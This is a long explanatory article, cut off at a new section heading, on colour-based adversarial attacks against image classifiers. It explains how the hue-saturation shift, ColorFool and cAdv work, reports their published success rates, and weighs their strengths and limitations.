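# Region-aware recolouring and colorization-based adversarial examples

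## How changing an image's colours can fool a classifier

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that labels what a picture shows, such as "car" or "pretzel". In a recolouring attack, the attacker changes a picture's colours but not its shapes, choosing the colours so that the classifier returns a wrong label while a person still sees the same thing. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) turned a grey road blue, and a classifier then labelled the picture a tench, a fish, although the car on the road was still clearly visible.

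Strong colour changes fool classifiers easily, but it is much harder to find ones that people will accept. A blue road, for example, looks wrong. ColorFool, cAdv, Natural Color Fool and adversarial colour enhancement are four methods that try to find acceptable changes. Researchers build such attacks mainly to learn where classifiers are weak. *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) also mentions that altered pictures could help protect the privacy of the people who post them.

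### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. For an original image x, an altered image x′ and a classifier f, the attacker wants f(x′) to be wrong. Replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a cat would achieve this trivially, so every definition also needs a rule that limits how x′ can differ from x.

Attacks usually have to keep the difference between the original image x and the altered image x′ within a fixed limit. An Lp-bounded attack must satisfy ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ε is the largest change allowed and p determines how it is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L0 counts the pixels that differ. With the L∞ norm and ε = 4/255, no red, green or blue value on the usual scale of 0 to 255 may change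 by more than 4, which people will rarely notice.

Such a bound is easy to check, but it is a poor proxy for human perception. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, point out that a picture with a small perturbation can still look unnatural, and recolouring attacks rely on the fact that a numerically huge change can look natural. Zhao and colleagues also question the aim behind the bound. Outside the laboratory, nobody compares the altered copy with the original, so the copy only has to be non-suspicious, meaning that it can differ visibly as long as it draws no attention when seen alone.

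Without the bound, something else has to tie x′ to x. The most exact proposal comes from Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing altered images on human raters. They start from a picture that has exactly one correct label, which the model gets right, and from a transformation that no Lp bound on the pixels defines. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

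1. People's most common label for x′ is the same as for x.
2. The model's label for x′ differs from the label people give it.
3. People's average rating of how modified the pictures look differs between altered and original pictures by no more than a tolerance, Δ.

Raters in SCOOTER use a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2, so if genuine photographs average 0.9, the altered ones must average between 0.7 and 1.1. Because the third condition compares averages, an attack can pass even if it produces a few lurid images, as long as many others are good.

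An earlier definition, in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018), required only that people see the same object and that the model's answer change. Yuan and colleagues add that x′ must be "natural", but their definition does not specify how to measure that. In ordinary use, then, "unrestricted" covers any picture altered without a small limit on pixel changes that people still label correctly. Whether the picture also passes for an unaltered photograph has to be tested.

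Requiring the model to classify the original image correctly also affects an attack's success rate, which is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong. Hosseini and Poovendran treat a clean photograph that the model already misclassifies as an adversarial example with zero perturbation, so their success rate includes some mistakes that the attack did not cause. Fazlija and colleagues exclude such photographs.

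### What the attacker has to work with

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's structure and all its learned parameters, and so can compute gradients. For every number the attacker can adjust, the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it pushes the model towards an error, and how strongly. The attacker adjusts the numbers slightly in that direction, recomputes the gradients, and repeats.

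A query attack uses only the model's outputs. The attacker submits an image, looks at the output and tries another. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of such attacks, separates those that need a score for every possible label from those that need only the final label. The second kind requires a weaker assumption about access, since a deployed system may well return only a label.

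In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the images using a substitute model, without contacting the target, and then shows them to the target in the hope that it makes the same mistakes. In the original version, as Mahmood and Rathbun describe it, the attacker first had the target label a set of training images, trained the substitute on those labels, and ran a white-box attack on it. The recolouring papers mostly skip the labelling and training and use an ordinary pretrained classifier as the substitute.

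Papers on these attacks use "black-box" in different senses. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) uses it for an attacker who sees the target's outputs, and refers to "unseen" classifiers when discussing transfer. Yuan and colleagues use "black-box" for transfer. "Black-box success rates" from different papers may therefore measure different abilities.

### Separating colour from lightness

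Image files usually store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, which combine information about lightness and hue. The Lab colour space separates lightness, L, from hue, which is described by a and b. L runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white). In the version that Shamsabadi and colleagues use, a runs from −128 (green) to +127 (red) and b from −128 (blue) to +127 (yellow).

A bright orange with red, green and blue values of 255, 165 and 0 has Lab values of roughly L = 75, a = 24 and b = 79, which means it is fairly light, slightly red and very yellow. If L stays at 75 while a changes to −18 and b to −35, the orange becomes a sky blue with red, green and blue values of about 75, 197 and 248. If a and b are set to zero instead, it becomes a light grey. A print that kept only L would show all three colours as the same grey. But changing the orange to sky blue raises its blue value by about 248,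 which is 62 times the change that the bound of 4/255 allows.

Recolouring can change pixel values greatly and still leave a picture readable, because the outlines, shading and texture of most objects show up as differences in lightness between neighbouring pixels, and people read black-and-white photographs without trouble. An attack that changes only the a and b colour channels keeps the black-and-white version of the image and changes its tints.

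The separation is imperfect. If two neighbouring surfaces differ only in hue, a change of tint can merge them. Lab also only approximates perceived lightness. Some combinations of L, a and b have no equivalent in red, green and blue, so software has to replace them with colours the file can hold, which may change the lightness slightly.

### Finding regions and guessing colours

To recolour sky differently from skin, an attacker must first find both, using a segmentation network that gives every pixel in a photograph one class label. ColorFool uses a network trained on ADE20K, a collection of about 25,000 photographs of everyday scenes that Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) present in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*. Natural Color Fool takes its colour data from the same collection. A single expert annotator outlined and named what was in the pictures, and the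 standard benchmark keeps the 150 classes that cover the most pixels. The network's output can be split into up to 150 region masks, one per class, each with a 1 wherever a pixel belongs to the class and a 0 everywhere else. Three people standing apart share one "person" mask, because the task does not separate individuals.

Masks contain mistakes, and so do the labels they are based on. When Zhou and colleagues had the annotator relabel 61 of the pictures six months later, the two versions agreed on 82.4% of pixels. In one picture, the same area was "snow" in one version and "ground" in the other. The test used the dataset's full open-ended vocabulary, so a fixed list of 150 classes would probably remove some of the disagreement over names, but it would not improve the outlines of trees and buildings, which the annotator traced with varying care. An attack that protects faces with a mask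 will recolour any part of a face that the mask misses.

A colorization network turns a grey photograph into a coloured one. Trained on many colour photographs, it receives the L channel and predicts a and b for every pixel. The task has no single right answer, since an umbrella in a grey picture could have been red or green. The network by Richard Zhang and colleagues, on which cAdv builds, therefore also gives each pixel a probability distribution over colours. This distribution should be narrow for a road, which is nearly always grey, and wide for an umbrella. A user can steer the result with colour hints, which consist of the true colours at a few locations and a mask marking those locations. The network then fills in the rest with colours that follow object boundaries and stay consistent over short distances. Because one picture has many natural colourings, Bhattad and colleagues reasoned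 that some of them may fool a classifier.

### The hue-saturation shift of 2018

The earliest recolouring attack, by Hosseini and Poovendran, used neither kind of network. It was based on shape bias, a finding from psychology that people give more weight to shape than to other features when they name new objects. A classifier with the same bias should recognise a frog of any colour. To change only the colour, Hosseini and Poovendran converted pictures to HSV, a colour space of hue, saturation and value. Hue is a position on a circle, numbered from 0 to 1, running from red through orange, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. Saturation is colourfulness, and value is the largest of the red, green and blue amounts.

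The attack draws one random number for hue, δH, and one for saturation, δS, and applies them to every pixel:

H′ = (H + δH) mod 1, S′ = S + δS (cut off at 0 and 1), V′ = V

If the classifier still gives its original answer, the attack draws new shifts, up to 1,000 times. The hue shift can take any value from the start. The saturation shift on try i, counting from zero, lies between −i/1000 and +i/1000, so the first try changes only hue, and large saturation changes become possible only after smaller ones have failed. Hosseini and Poovendran apply the same shift to every pixel because changing each pixel randomly would cover the picture in visible noise. In the terms above, this is the least demanding kind of query attack because it needs only the model's final label.

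Shifting the colours cut the accuracy of a network called VGG16 from 93.6% to 5.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail photographs in ten classes. For more than 14% of the pictures, the first shift tried was enough to fool the network. By searching over the same two numbers, the attack also produced a wrong label chosen in advance in 35.4% of attempts.

The recoloured images can look unnatural to people. Skin has a hue of about 0.05, between red and orange, and adding 0.28 makes it 0.33, which is green. The same shift takes a blue sky from about 0.55 to 0.83, a magenta, and turns green grass blue. No single rotation of the colour circle suits all three, so something is nearly certain to look wrong in a picture with several familiar things. Keeping V fixed also does not keep lightness constant. Pure yellow and pure blue both have the maximum V, but their L is about 97 and 32, so rotating the hue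 by half a turn can make a pale patch dark.

Zhao and colleagues later called the images "not visually acceptable", and Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, attribute the unnatural colours to the uniform shift. Both groups were proposing competing methods, but Hosseini and Poovendran gave little evidence that their images looked natural. They showed sample pictures but ran no test with human raters, and the pictures were only 32 pixels on a side, a size at which odd colours bother a viewer less.

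### Who or what chooses the colours

ColorFool recolours both sensitive and non-sensitive regions of an image. Walls and curtains may take any colour, sky, water and vegetation change within set ranges, and only people keep their original colours. Accounts of the later methods, however, often suggest that they recolour only the non-sensitive regions, and Fazlija and colleagues write that ColorFool changes colours "exclusively" there. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes almost the opposite, with ColorFool finding the colour-sensitive regions and shifting those.

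The other three recolour the whole image rather than selected regions. cAdv reduces the image to its lightness and colours all of it again. Natural Color Fool picks target colours for each class, but blends them into a single colour mapping that it applies to every pixel. *Adversarial Color Enhancement* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) also applies one simple filter to the whole image. The last two preserve shapes without holding L fixed, because pixels that start with the same colour also end with the same colour.

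All four attacks constrain the colours they use, but the constraints come from different sources. An attack's colour prior is the rule or data that determines which colours are plausible for a part of an image. ColorFool's prior is a hand-written list of four kinds of region whose colours people care about. cAdv relies on what a colorization network has learned, and Natural Color Fool on colours measured in real photographs. Adversarial colour enhancement has no rule for particular regions such as skies or faces. It adjusts colours with a simple curve, of the kind photographers use for retouching, on the assumption that this will not take any colour too far.

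## ColorFool and its fixed list of colour-sensitive regions

ColorFool's list of protected regions is short because people know in advance what colour only a few things should be. A viewer would notice green skin at once but couldn't tell from a photograph whether a stranger's curtains should be red or green. Shamsabadi and colleagues name four kinds of region where an unusual colour would draw attention: people, sky, vegetation and water. If they are right, an attacker who treats these four carefully can recolour the rest of the picture freely, which indoors may be nearly all of it.

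The first example in the ColorFool paper suggests that recolouring only a person's surroundings can be enough to fool a classifier. The classifier had labelled a photograph of a person "suit". After ColorFool changed the colours of the surroundings and kept those of the person, the label became "racket". The hue-saturation shift of 2018 could not have produced that image, because it rotates the hues of skin and wallpaper by the same amount.

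Like the older attack, ColorFool needs only the classifier's final label and no training for each picture. Its result is also easy to describe, because the sky's colour shifts by one amount and the walls' by another. Zhao and colleagues rank it as the best earlier colour attack that people can interpret directly. Critics such as Fazlija and colleagues also accept the premise.

### How the attack works

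ColorFool starts by recording the classifier's label for the clean photograph. Right or wrong, this is the label it tries to change. It then proceeds as follows:

1. A segmentation network trained on ADE20K divides the picture into region masks. ColorFool sorts the network's 150 classes into people, vegetation (such as grass and trees), water (seas, rivers, waterfalls, swimming pools and lakes), sky, and everything else.
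2. It converts the picture to Lab and finds the lowest and highest a and b values in each area of vegetation, water and sky. These determine how far the area may move.
3. On trial n out of a maximum of N, it draws random shifts in a and b. People always get a shift of zero. Vegetation, water and sky get shifts from their permitted ranges. Everything else gets shifts from −127 to 128 on both axes.
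4. It multiplies each shift by n/N, adds the result to every pixel in the region, and converts the picture back to red, green and blue.
5. If the classifier now gives a different label, the attack stops and keeps the picture. If not, it goes back to step 3 and draws new shifts, until it has used all N trials.

For a single pixel, the change in step 4 is

(L, a, b) → (L, a + (n/N)·Nᵃ, b + (n/N)·Nᵇ)

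where Nᵃ and Nᵇ are the shifts drawn for the pixel's region. All the pixels of a region move together, so the differences between neighbouring leaves or bricks survive, and L does not change at all.

The factor n/N keeps the early colour changes small. If N is 1,000, a wall's colour can shift by at most about 0.13 units on the first trial and 13 on the hundredth, and the full range is available only on the last. Because ColorFool stops as soon as the label changes, pictures that fool the classifier easily come out almost unaltered, and the garish results come from pictures that needed many trials.

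It is not quite clear whether the unprotected regions can change colour independently. The original formula uses one pair of shifts for all of them, so a wall and a car in front of it would take the same tint. In their later paper on learnable filters, Shamsabadi and colleagues restate the method with a separate pair for each region, which would let the wall turn green and the car purple. Under the original formula, the attack searches over at most eight numbers, two each for vegetation, water, sky and the rest.

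### Where sky, water and vegetation may end up

The zero lines of a and b divide all tints into four quadrants. The permitted ranges in the paper's table follow from the requirement that, at full strength, every pixel of a region must end in the right quadrant. Vegetation must end in the green-yellow quadrant, with a between −128 and 0 and b between 0 and 127. Sky and water must end in the green-blue quadrant, with both values between −128 and 0.

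This requirement and the region's extreme values determine the range of allowed shifts. Let l be the lowest a value in a patch of sky and u the highest. The shift must not take l below −128, and it must bring u to 0 or less, so it must lie between −128 − l and −u. The same limits apply to b for sky and water, with l and u now the lowest and highest b values. For vegetation, b must stay on the yellow side, so the shift must lie between −l and 127 − u.

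For a sky whose a values run from −12 to 4 and b values from −38 to −6, the allowed shifts are −116 to −4 for a and −90 to 6 for b. If N is 1,000 and trial 100 draws the pair (−60, −50), the attack multiplies it by 0.1, so the sky's colour shifts by only (−6, −5). Its a values then run from −18 to −2 and its b values from −43 to −11, a slightly stronger blue that few viewers would question.

On trial 1,000, the same draw would apply in full and move the middle of the sky's range to a = −64 and b = −72. An image file cannot hold that colour at a lightness of 75, and clipping each channel to 0–255 gives a bright cyan with a lightness of about 81.

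The quadrants also allow a wide range of colours. The pair (−60, 6) is within the limits for this sky and would turn it turquoise at full strength. The rule excludes pink and orange skies, but it relies on the attack starting with small colour shifts to keep the permitted colours moderate.

### Sunsets, autumn leaves and stray pixels

The original colours of some skies fall outside the quadrant that ColorFool assigns to them. The following cases are derived from the formula, and Shamsabadi and colleagues do not report them.

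Suppose a red sunset has a values from 15 to 55 and b values from 5 to 60. Its allowed shifts are −143 to −55 for a and −133 to −60 for b. Neither range includes zero, so every draw pushes the sunset away from red and yellow towards green and blue. With N at 1,000, a draw on trial 100 moves it by between 5 and 15 units on each axis, which only dulls it. By the last trial it is an ordinary blue or blue-green sky, possibly above a landscape that is still lit orange.

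Recolouring works better on autumn leaves. Their a values range from 10 to 45 and their b values from 20 to 65. At full strength, ColorFool can make them more or less yellow but must shift them at least 45 units towards green. The result is summer foliage, which looks normal to someone who has never seen the original. Forcing a region into its usual colours can therefore help the attacker even when the original colours were unusual. However, the new colours can look wrong if they don't fit the rest of the scene. For instance, ColorFool draws a lake's colour shift at random, separately from the sky's, so the sky's reflection in the lake may no longer match the sky.

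If a region's colours vary too widely, ColorFool has no valid shift to sample. For a twilight sky that runs from deep blue at b = −65 to orange at b = 70, the shift would have to be at least −63 and at most −70, which is impossible. This happens whenever a region spans more than 128 units on either axis (127 for the b axis of vegetation). The published description has no fallback for such regions.

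Because the limits depend on the lowest and highest values, a single misplaced pixel can change them. Suppose the sky mask in the earlier example includes part of a pure red kite, with a = 80 and b = 67. The permitted range for the a shift shrinks from [−116, −4] to [−116, −80]. Every full-strength draw must then move the entire sky at least 80 units towards green to bring the kite into the quadrant. Using the 1st and 99th percentiles, for example, instead of the extremes would avoid most of this effect.

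### How often it fools the classifier it attacks

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the attack on three sets of pictures. From Private-Places365, a collection of photographs of places, they used 50 pictures from each of 60 scene classes that a privacy competition had marked as sensitive. From ImageNet, a collection of object photographs in 1,000 classes, they used three random pictures per class. They also used all 10,000 test thumbnails from CIFAR-10. They attacked two related networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, and an older, weaker one, AlexNet.

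To measure how much the protected list lowers the attack's success rate, the ColorFool paper also tests ColorFool-r, which drops the list and its colour ranges so that every region can take any tint. The table gives the success rates of both versions and of the hue-saturation shift, each against the classifier that the attack was querying.

| Pictures | Classifier | Accuracy on clean pictures | ColorFool | ColorFool-r | Hue-saturation shift |
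|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private-Places365 | ResNet-50 | 55.4% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 93.6% |
| Private-Places365 | ResNet-18 | 52.7% | 97.1% | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| Private-Places365 | AlexNet | 46.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 97.5% | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 97.1% | 95.4% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 72.2% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 72.6% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 88.9% |
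| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 64.9% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 93.1% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 51.7% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

ColorFool changed the label in 91.7% to 100% of cases. Protecting people and limiting changes to sky, water and vegetation lowered its success rate by at most about three percentage points, which is good evidence that an attacker can leave these regions largely unchanged. On CIFAR-10 the restricted version did slightly better, possibly because ColorFool shifts the colours of sky, water and the other regions in different directions, while a version without the list may give the whole picture one tint.

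Shamsabadi and colleagues count a success whenever the label differs from the label for the clean picture, and they divide by all pictures, so these success rates do not measure how often ColorFool turned a right answer into a wrong one. ResNet-50 misclassified almost 45% of the clean Private-Places365 photographs, and a success on one of those means that a wrong label changed to another label, possibly the correct one. The definition by Fazlija and colleagues would exclude all of those photographs. The problem affects the CIFAR-10 results for the two ResNets least, because those networks classified about 94% of the clean pictures correctly.

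Comparisons with Lp-bounded attacks also need care. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, DeepFool and SparseFool, which use gradients to find very small changes, reached success rates of 98.3% and 98.7%, while the Basic Iterative Method reached 87.3%. ColorFool comes impressively close to methods with full access to the network by randomly drawing a few numbers, but it has no limit on how much it can change pixels. Mahmood and Rathbun warn against comparing success rates across attacks that work under different limits. They record ColorFool as having no distance limit and no query budget, although N is in effect a query budget, since each trial uses one query.

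cAdv, the closest rival at the time, is missing from these experiments. Shamsabadi and colleagues left it out because its code was not yet available.

Because the shifts are random, a second run on the same picture can give a different result. The ColorFool paper measures this with 500 runs on each of thirteen ImageNet pictures from different classes, against ResNet-50, the most accurate of the three classifiers. For the pictures that fooled the network in every run, the typical number of trials was low and varied little. Most runs on a given picture also ended with the same wrong label, although the colours differed from run to run. This suggests that each picture is prone to one particular misclassification, which many different recolourings can cause. Thirteen pictures are too few to estimate what share of pictures the attack sometimes fails on, but someone who dislikes the colours of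 one result can usually run the attack again and get another.

### Is the list right?

The list and its ranges are based more on judgement than on measurement. Shamsabadi and colleagues say the ranges come from the colours people recommend for objects in grey pictures, citing research on colorization. That research deals with how to colour a photograph plausibly, which is related to, but different from, the question of which wrong colours people notice. Shamsabadi and colleagues did not show people altered pictures to test whether a purple lawn bothers them more than a purple dog.

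Many ImageNet classes are animals, and others are fruit or vegetables, but ColorFool's list includes none of these. ColorFool may therefore turn a golden retriever green or a banana blue. Zhao and colleagues inspected its images and found that unrealistic colours usually appeared on things the list did not cover. The list is also too strict in places. The "person" mask normally covers clothes as well as skin, so a shirt that could plausibly be any colour keeps its original one.

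An explicit list is at least easy to correct. The segmentation network already has classes for animals and food, so an attacker could add them to the protected group with a shift of zero, as for people. Giving them colour ranges would be harder, because "food" includes both bananas and strawberries, and no single quadrant suits both. But in a close-up of a dog, protecting the animal completely may leave little to recolour except the lawn, which is also on the list.

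The experiments do not show whether the list improves the images. Shamsabadi and colleagues describe the colours from ColorFool-r as unrealistic and those from ColorFool as natural, but the two score almost the same on the automatic quality measure they used, and they ran no study with human raters. Yuan and colleagues criticise colour attacks in general for restricting their changes too much in order to look natural, and so transferring less well.

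### What happens when a mask is wrong

Even with a perfect list of sensitive regions, ColorFool needs accurate masks. If the "person" mask misses a hand, the hand's colour may shift by up to 64 units on either axis halfway through the trials. Zhao and colleagues conclude that how acceptable the images look depends strongly on how good the segmentation is, and they noticed artefacts where the network had not separated regions cleanly. These errors are easy to see because the boundaries are sharp. Each pixel belongs wholly to one region, so where the mask cuts a few pixels into someone's hair, a fringe of the hair takes on the colour of the wall.

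A mask that covers too much does less damage than one that covers too little. If the "person" mask includes part of a chair, that part keeps its original colour. An attacker could therefore enlarge the mask by a few pixels on every side, but that would leave a thin rim of unaltered wall around the person, which is conspicuous once the wall's colour has changed a lot. Mask errors matter least in the early trials, when all the colour shifts are small.

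The dependence on masks also restricts where the attack is useful. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) notes that ColorFool needs a fine-grained segmentation, and that giving different objects different colours is easy in an image file but difficult or unrealistic in a physical scene. Someone can use ColorFool to alter a photograph before posting it, but fooling a camera in the street would require recolouring the physical objects in view.

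### The price of searching at random

ColorFool draws new shifts in each trial without using the results of earlier trials, even if one almost succeeded. Starting with small shifts increases the number of failed trials. If a picture needs shifts of at least 60% strength and N is 1,000, the first 599 trials cannot succeed.

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, ColorFool took 40 seconds per image with a limit of 500 trials, while gradient-based attacks took 10 to 15 seconds with 100 steps. ColorFool fooled the network under attack, Inception-V3, on only 60.2% of 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, compared with 93.0% for cAdv and 88.7% for Zhao and colleagues' own colour filter. Shamsabadi and colleagues found success rates of over 90% for ColorFool. The difference may come from the network, the pictures or the limit on trials, and the two experiments do not separate these. Zhao and colleagues also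 had their own method to promote, but another of their tests also suggests that random search is less effective than using gradients. When they replaced their filter's gradients with random draws, it became much weaker, even with ten times as many trials.

ColorFool needs neither gradients nor a substitute network, because it queries the classifier it attacks. In the original tests, it fooled that classifier more than 90% of the time. Mahmood and Rathbun overlook that ColorFool already uses queries when they suggest that a query-based version might improve on its "black-box" success rates, which are below 50%. Those rates are for transfer to classifiers that the attack did not query.

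ColorFool can also recolour images of any size directly and return them at full resolution, because it changes a few numbers per region. Lp-bounded attacks, by contrast, typically compute a separate change for every pixel at the resolution the network accepts, and the colorization network inside cAdv takes only images of 224 by 224 pixels.

ColorFool is slow because of its search, not its list. An attacker with access to the network's gradients could keep the masks and colour ranges and use the gradients to choose the shifts, since adding a constant to the a and b channels is easy to differentiate through. Zhao and colleagues criticise ColorFool, but they expect that constraints based on image content, like ColorFool's, would improve their own filter.

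## cAdv and the colour judgement of a colorization network

ColorFool may turn a banana blue because its list of colour rules doesn't cover bananas. A complete list would need a rule for every kind of thing that appears in photographs, and many of the rules would be complicated. An apple, for instance, can be red, green or yellow but is hardly ever blue. A colorization network learns such regularities from data. cAdv, the attack by Bhattad and colleagues, therefore searches among such a network's colourings of a photograph for one that the classifier mislabels.

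### The case for a learned colour prior

The apple example comes from *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016), in which Zhang, Isola and Efros trained a network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Training data is easy to obtain because any colour photograph supplies both the grey input and the correct colours. The network learns to use shapes and textures to distinguish areas such as grass and sky, and learns which colours usually go with each. ImageNet mostly shows objects, so the training also covers the animals, fruit and vegetables that ColorFool leaves unprotected.

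The network's colours follow the outlines of objects, so an attacker can change the colours greatly without adding fine noise to the picture. An attacker with white-box access can also compute gradients through the network instead of choosing colours at random, as ColorFool does. Zhao and colleagues, who proposed a competing method, concede that cAdv's images look more acceptable than those from random search.

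All this depends on how plausible the network's colours are. In a test of the 2016 network, people saw a real photograph and a recoloured version for one second each and had to pick the fake. They chose wrongly on 32% of trials, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. For some pictures, people took the network's version for the real one at least half the time, perhaps because the camera had captured the true colours badly and the network produced more typical ones. Its common failures were confusing red and blue, colouring widely separated parts of a picture inconsistently, and giving cluttered indoor scenes a brownish tint.

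cAdv uses a successor that accepts colour hints, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors*, built for people who want to colour grey photographs themselves. It fooled people on 18.6% of trials without hints and on 30.0% after novices had spent a minute adding some. The network's own guesses are therefore often unconvincing, and a few good hints help a lot.

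### The inputs and the two objectives

The 2017 network takes as input the lightness channel L, the colour hints H, and a mask M that marks where the hints are. Without the mask, a hint that a spot is grey would look the same as no hint, because a and b are both zero for grey.

In the formulas below, C is the colorization network, θ its learned weights, F the classifier and t a wrong label that the attacker chooses. The loss J is the cross-entropy, which for a single target label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that F assigns to t. J falls from 4.6 to 0.1 as that probability rises from 1% to 90%, so lowering J pushes the classifier towards the attacker's label.

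Bhattad and colleagues tried two ways of lowering it. One is to alter the colorization network itself:

minimise over θ: J(F(C(L, H, M; θ)), t)

The other is to freeze the weights and alter the hints and the mask:

minimise over H and M: J(F(C(L, H, M; θ)), t)

Altering the weights is the easier optimisation, but it gives unrealistic colours, such as the blue road that made a classifier label a car "tench". The network stores what it has learned about plausible colours in its weights, and nothing in the objective rewards keeping it. After enough changes, C just paints whatever colours the classifier associates with the target. Hints do not prevent this, because the altered network can learn to ignore them.

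Bhattad and colleagues therefore prefer to optimise the hints and mask. They found that changing only one of them takes longer and gives slightly worse results than changing both together. Each iteration colours the picture, runs the classifier on it, and computes gradients back through both networks to the hints and mask. The attack stops when the classifier gives the target label and its confidence changes by no more than 0.05 from one iteration to the next. ColorFool, by contrast, stops at the first picture that changes the label, however narrowly.

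The ColorFool paper is misleading about cAdv on this point. It calls the attack BigAdv, after an earlier title that began "Big but Imperceptible", and its formula covers only the variant that alters the weights. Shamsabadi and colleagues also say the attack needs a computationally intensive training phase. The colorization network does need such training, but an attacker can download one that is already trained.

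With the network's weights frozen, the attacker can still adjust the hints and the mask. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the hints contain 100,352 numbers and the mask 50,176. The total, 150,528, equals the number of red, green and blue values in the image, so cAdv searches over as many numbers as an attack that changes every pixel directly. ColorFool's original formula has at most eight numbers to adjust. cAdv's colours stay smooth because every change passes through the colorization network.

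### How cAdv chooses which colours to preserve

Where ColorFool uses its list, cAdv measures how uncertain the colorization network is about each part of the picture:

1. It blurs the a and b channels of the original photograph slightly, so that isolated specks do not affect the grouping.
2. It sorts the pixels into eight clusters of similar colour with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves the centres until they settle.
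3. For each pixel, it takes the network's probability distribution over colours and computes the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is.
4. It averages the entropy over each cluster.
5. It picks the k clusters with the lowest averages and draws the colour hints from the true colours at locations inside them.

The entropy of a pixel is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th colour. Suppose the network gives a road pixel a 90% chance of being one shade of grey and a 10% chance of being another. Its entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An umbrella pixel with five equally likely colours has an entropy of ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. The attack would therefore take hints from a road cluster before an umbrella cluster, so it would start with a grey road and leave the umbrella's colour open.

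The network divides the possible a and b values into 313 bins, each 10 units wide on both axes, so the entropy could be as high as ln 313, or 5.75 nats. Zhang and colleagues describe training labels that spread each true colour over its ten nearest bins. If a network reproduced those labels perfectly, even a pixel that was certainly grey would have an entropy of about 1.3 nats. This matters little to cAdv, which uses only the ranking of the clusters.

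The ranking depends on the picture rather than a fixed list, so nobody has to decide in advance which objects count as sensitive. A lawn and a banana should have low entropy, because the network was trained on many examples of them and they vary little in colour, while a parrot should have high entropy.

However, entropy measures how predictable a colour is from the greyscale image, while an attacker wants to know whether a person would notice a change. Low entropy and high sensitivity to change usually go together, but a distribution split between two similar greys has higher entropy than one concentrated on a single grey, even though nobody would care which of the two greys a road was.

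### How many hints to give

Using more hints keeps the picture closer to its original colours, and so does drawing them from more clusters (k). With k = 1, all the hints come from the most predictable colour group and the rest of the picture can vary widely, while with k = 8 they come from the whole picture. Bhattad and colleagues chose 50 hints from four clusters as the best compromise between varied colours, realism and robustness to defences.

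With too few hints, the picture may take on unnatural colours, and with as many as 500, cAdv often produced unrealistic patches. Bhattad and colleagues attribute these patches to a conflict in the optimisation, which has to find colours that fool the classifier while hundreds of hints keep the picture close to its true colours.

Measurements of the colorization network support this explanation. As Zhang and colleagues gave it more true colours at random points, its pictures kept getting closer to the originals, up to about 500 points. The network can therefore handle 500 hints when they are consistent, and the problems probably start when the attack changes some of them. At 224 by 224 pixels, 500 hints spread over the whole picture would be about ten pixels apart, so a changed hint would be close to others that still have the old colour.

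Even 50 hints is far more than the network usually received in training. Zhang and colleagues simulated users by drawing the number of hints at random, with an average of seven or eight, so fewer than two pictures in a thousand would have had 50 or more. They also revealed all the true colours for 1% of training pictures, to teach the network to copy hints, but it received few examples between a handful of hints and full colour.

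### Success against the attacked model

cAdv reached the attacker's chosen label more than 99% of the time on each of three ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. This is a harder goal than ColorFool's, which counts any change of label as a success. A picture of a golf cart, for example, had to become a merganser, a kind of duck, and no other wrong answer would do. However, cAdv had the classifiers' gradients, which ColorFool does without, and the test pictures came from only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

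Zhao and colleagues measured a lower rate, with cAdv fooling Inception-V3 on 91.8% of 1,000 pictures. They set k to 8 to get the most realistic colours. There are only eight clusters, so this setting takes hints from all of them and the entropy ranking has no effect. The result shows that cAdv still works well when hints cover every cluster, but it doesn't test the rule for choosing between clusters.

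The method also works on vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of square patches. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Sahay adapted it to these classifiers and replaced the colorization network with a newer one called ColTran. The attack succeeded on 92.0% to 93.1% of pictures for three vision transformers, and on 90.0% for a hybrid with a conventional network. ColTran gave less control over how far the colours moved, and Sahay notes that pictures with large colour changes stopped looking like photographs.

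Bhattad and colleagues also attacked an image-captioning model, which writes a sentence about a picture instead of choosing a label. They replaced one word of the model's original caption and used the result as the target. In their examples the second word becomes "dog", so a caption beginning "a man" would change to one beginning "a dog". The attack still adjusts only the hints and mask, but its loss now sums the cross-entropy over the words of the target caption. Little else has to change, because the colorization network does not depend on the model under attack. The same paper proposes a second attack, tAdv, which alters texture.

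### Clusters of colour are not objects

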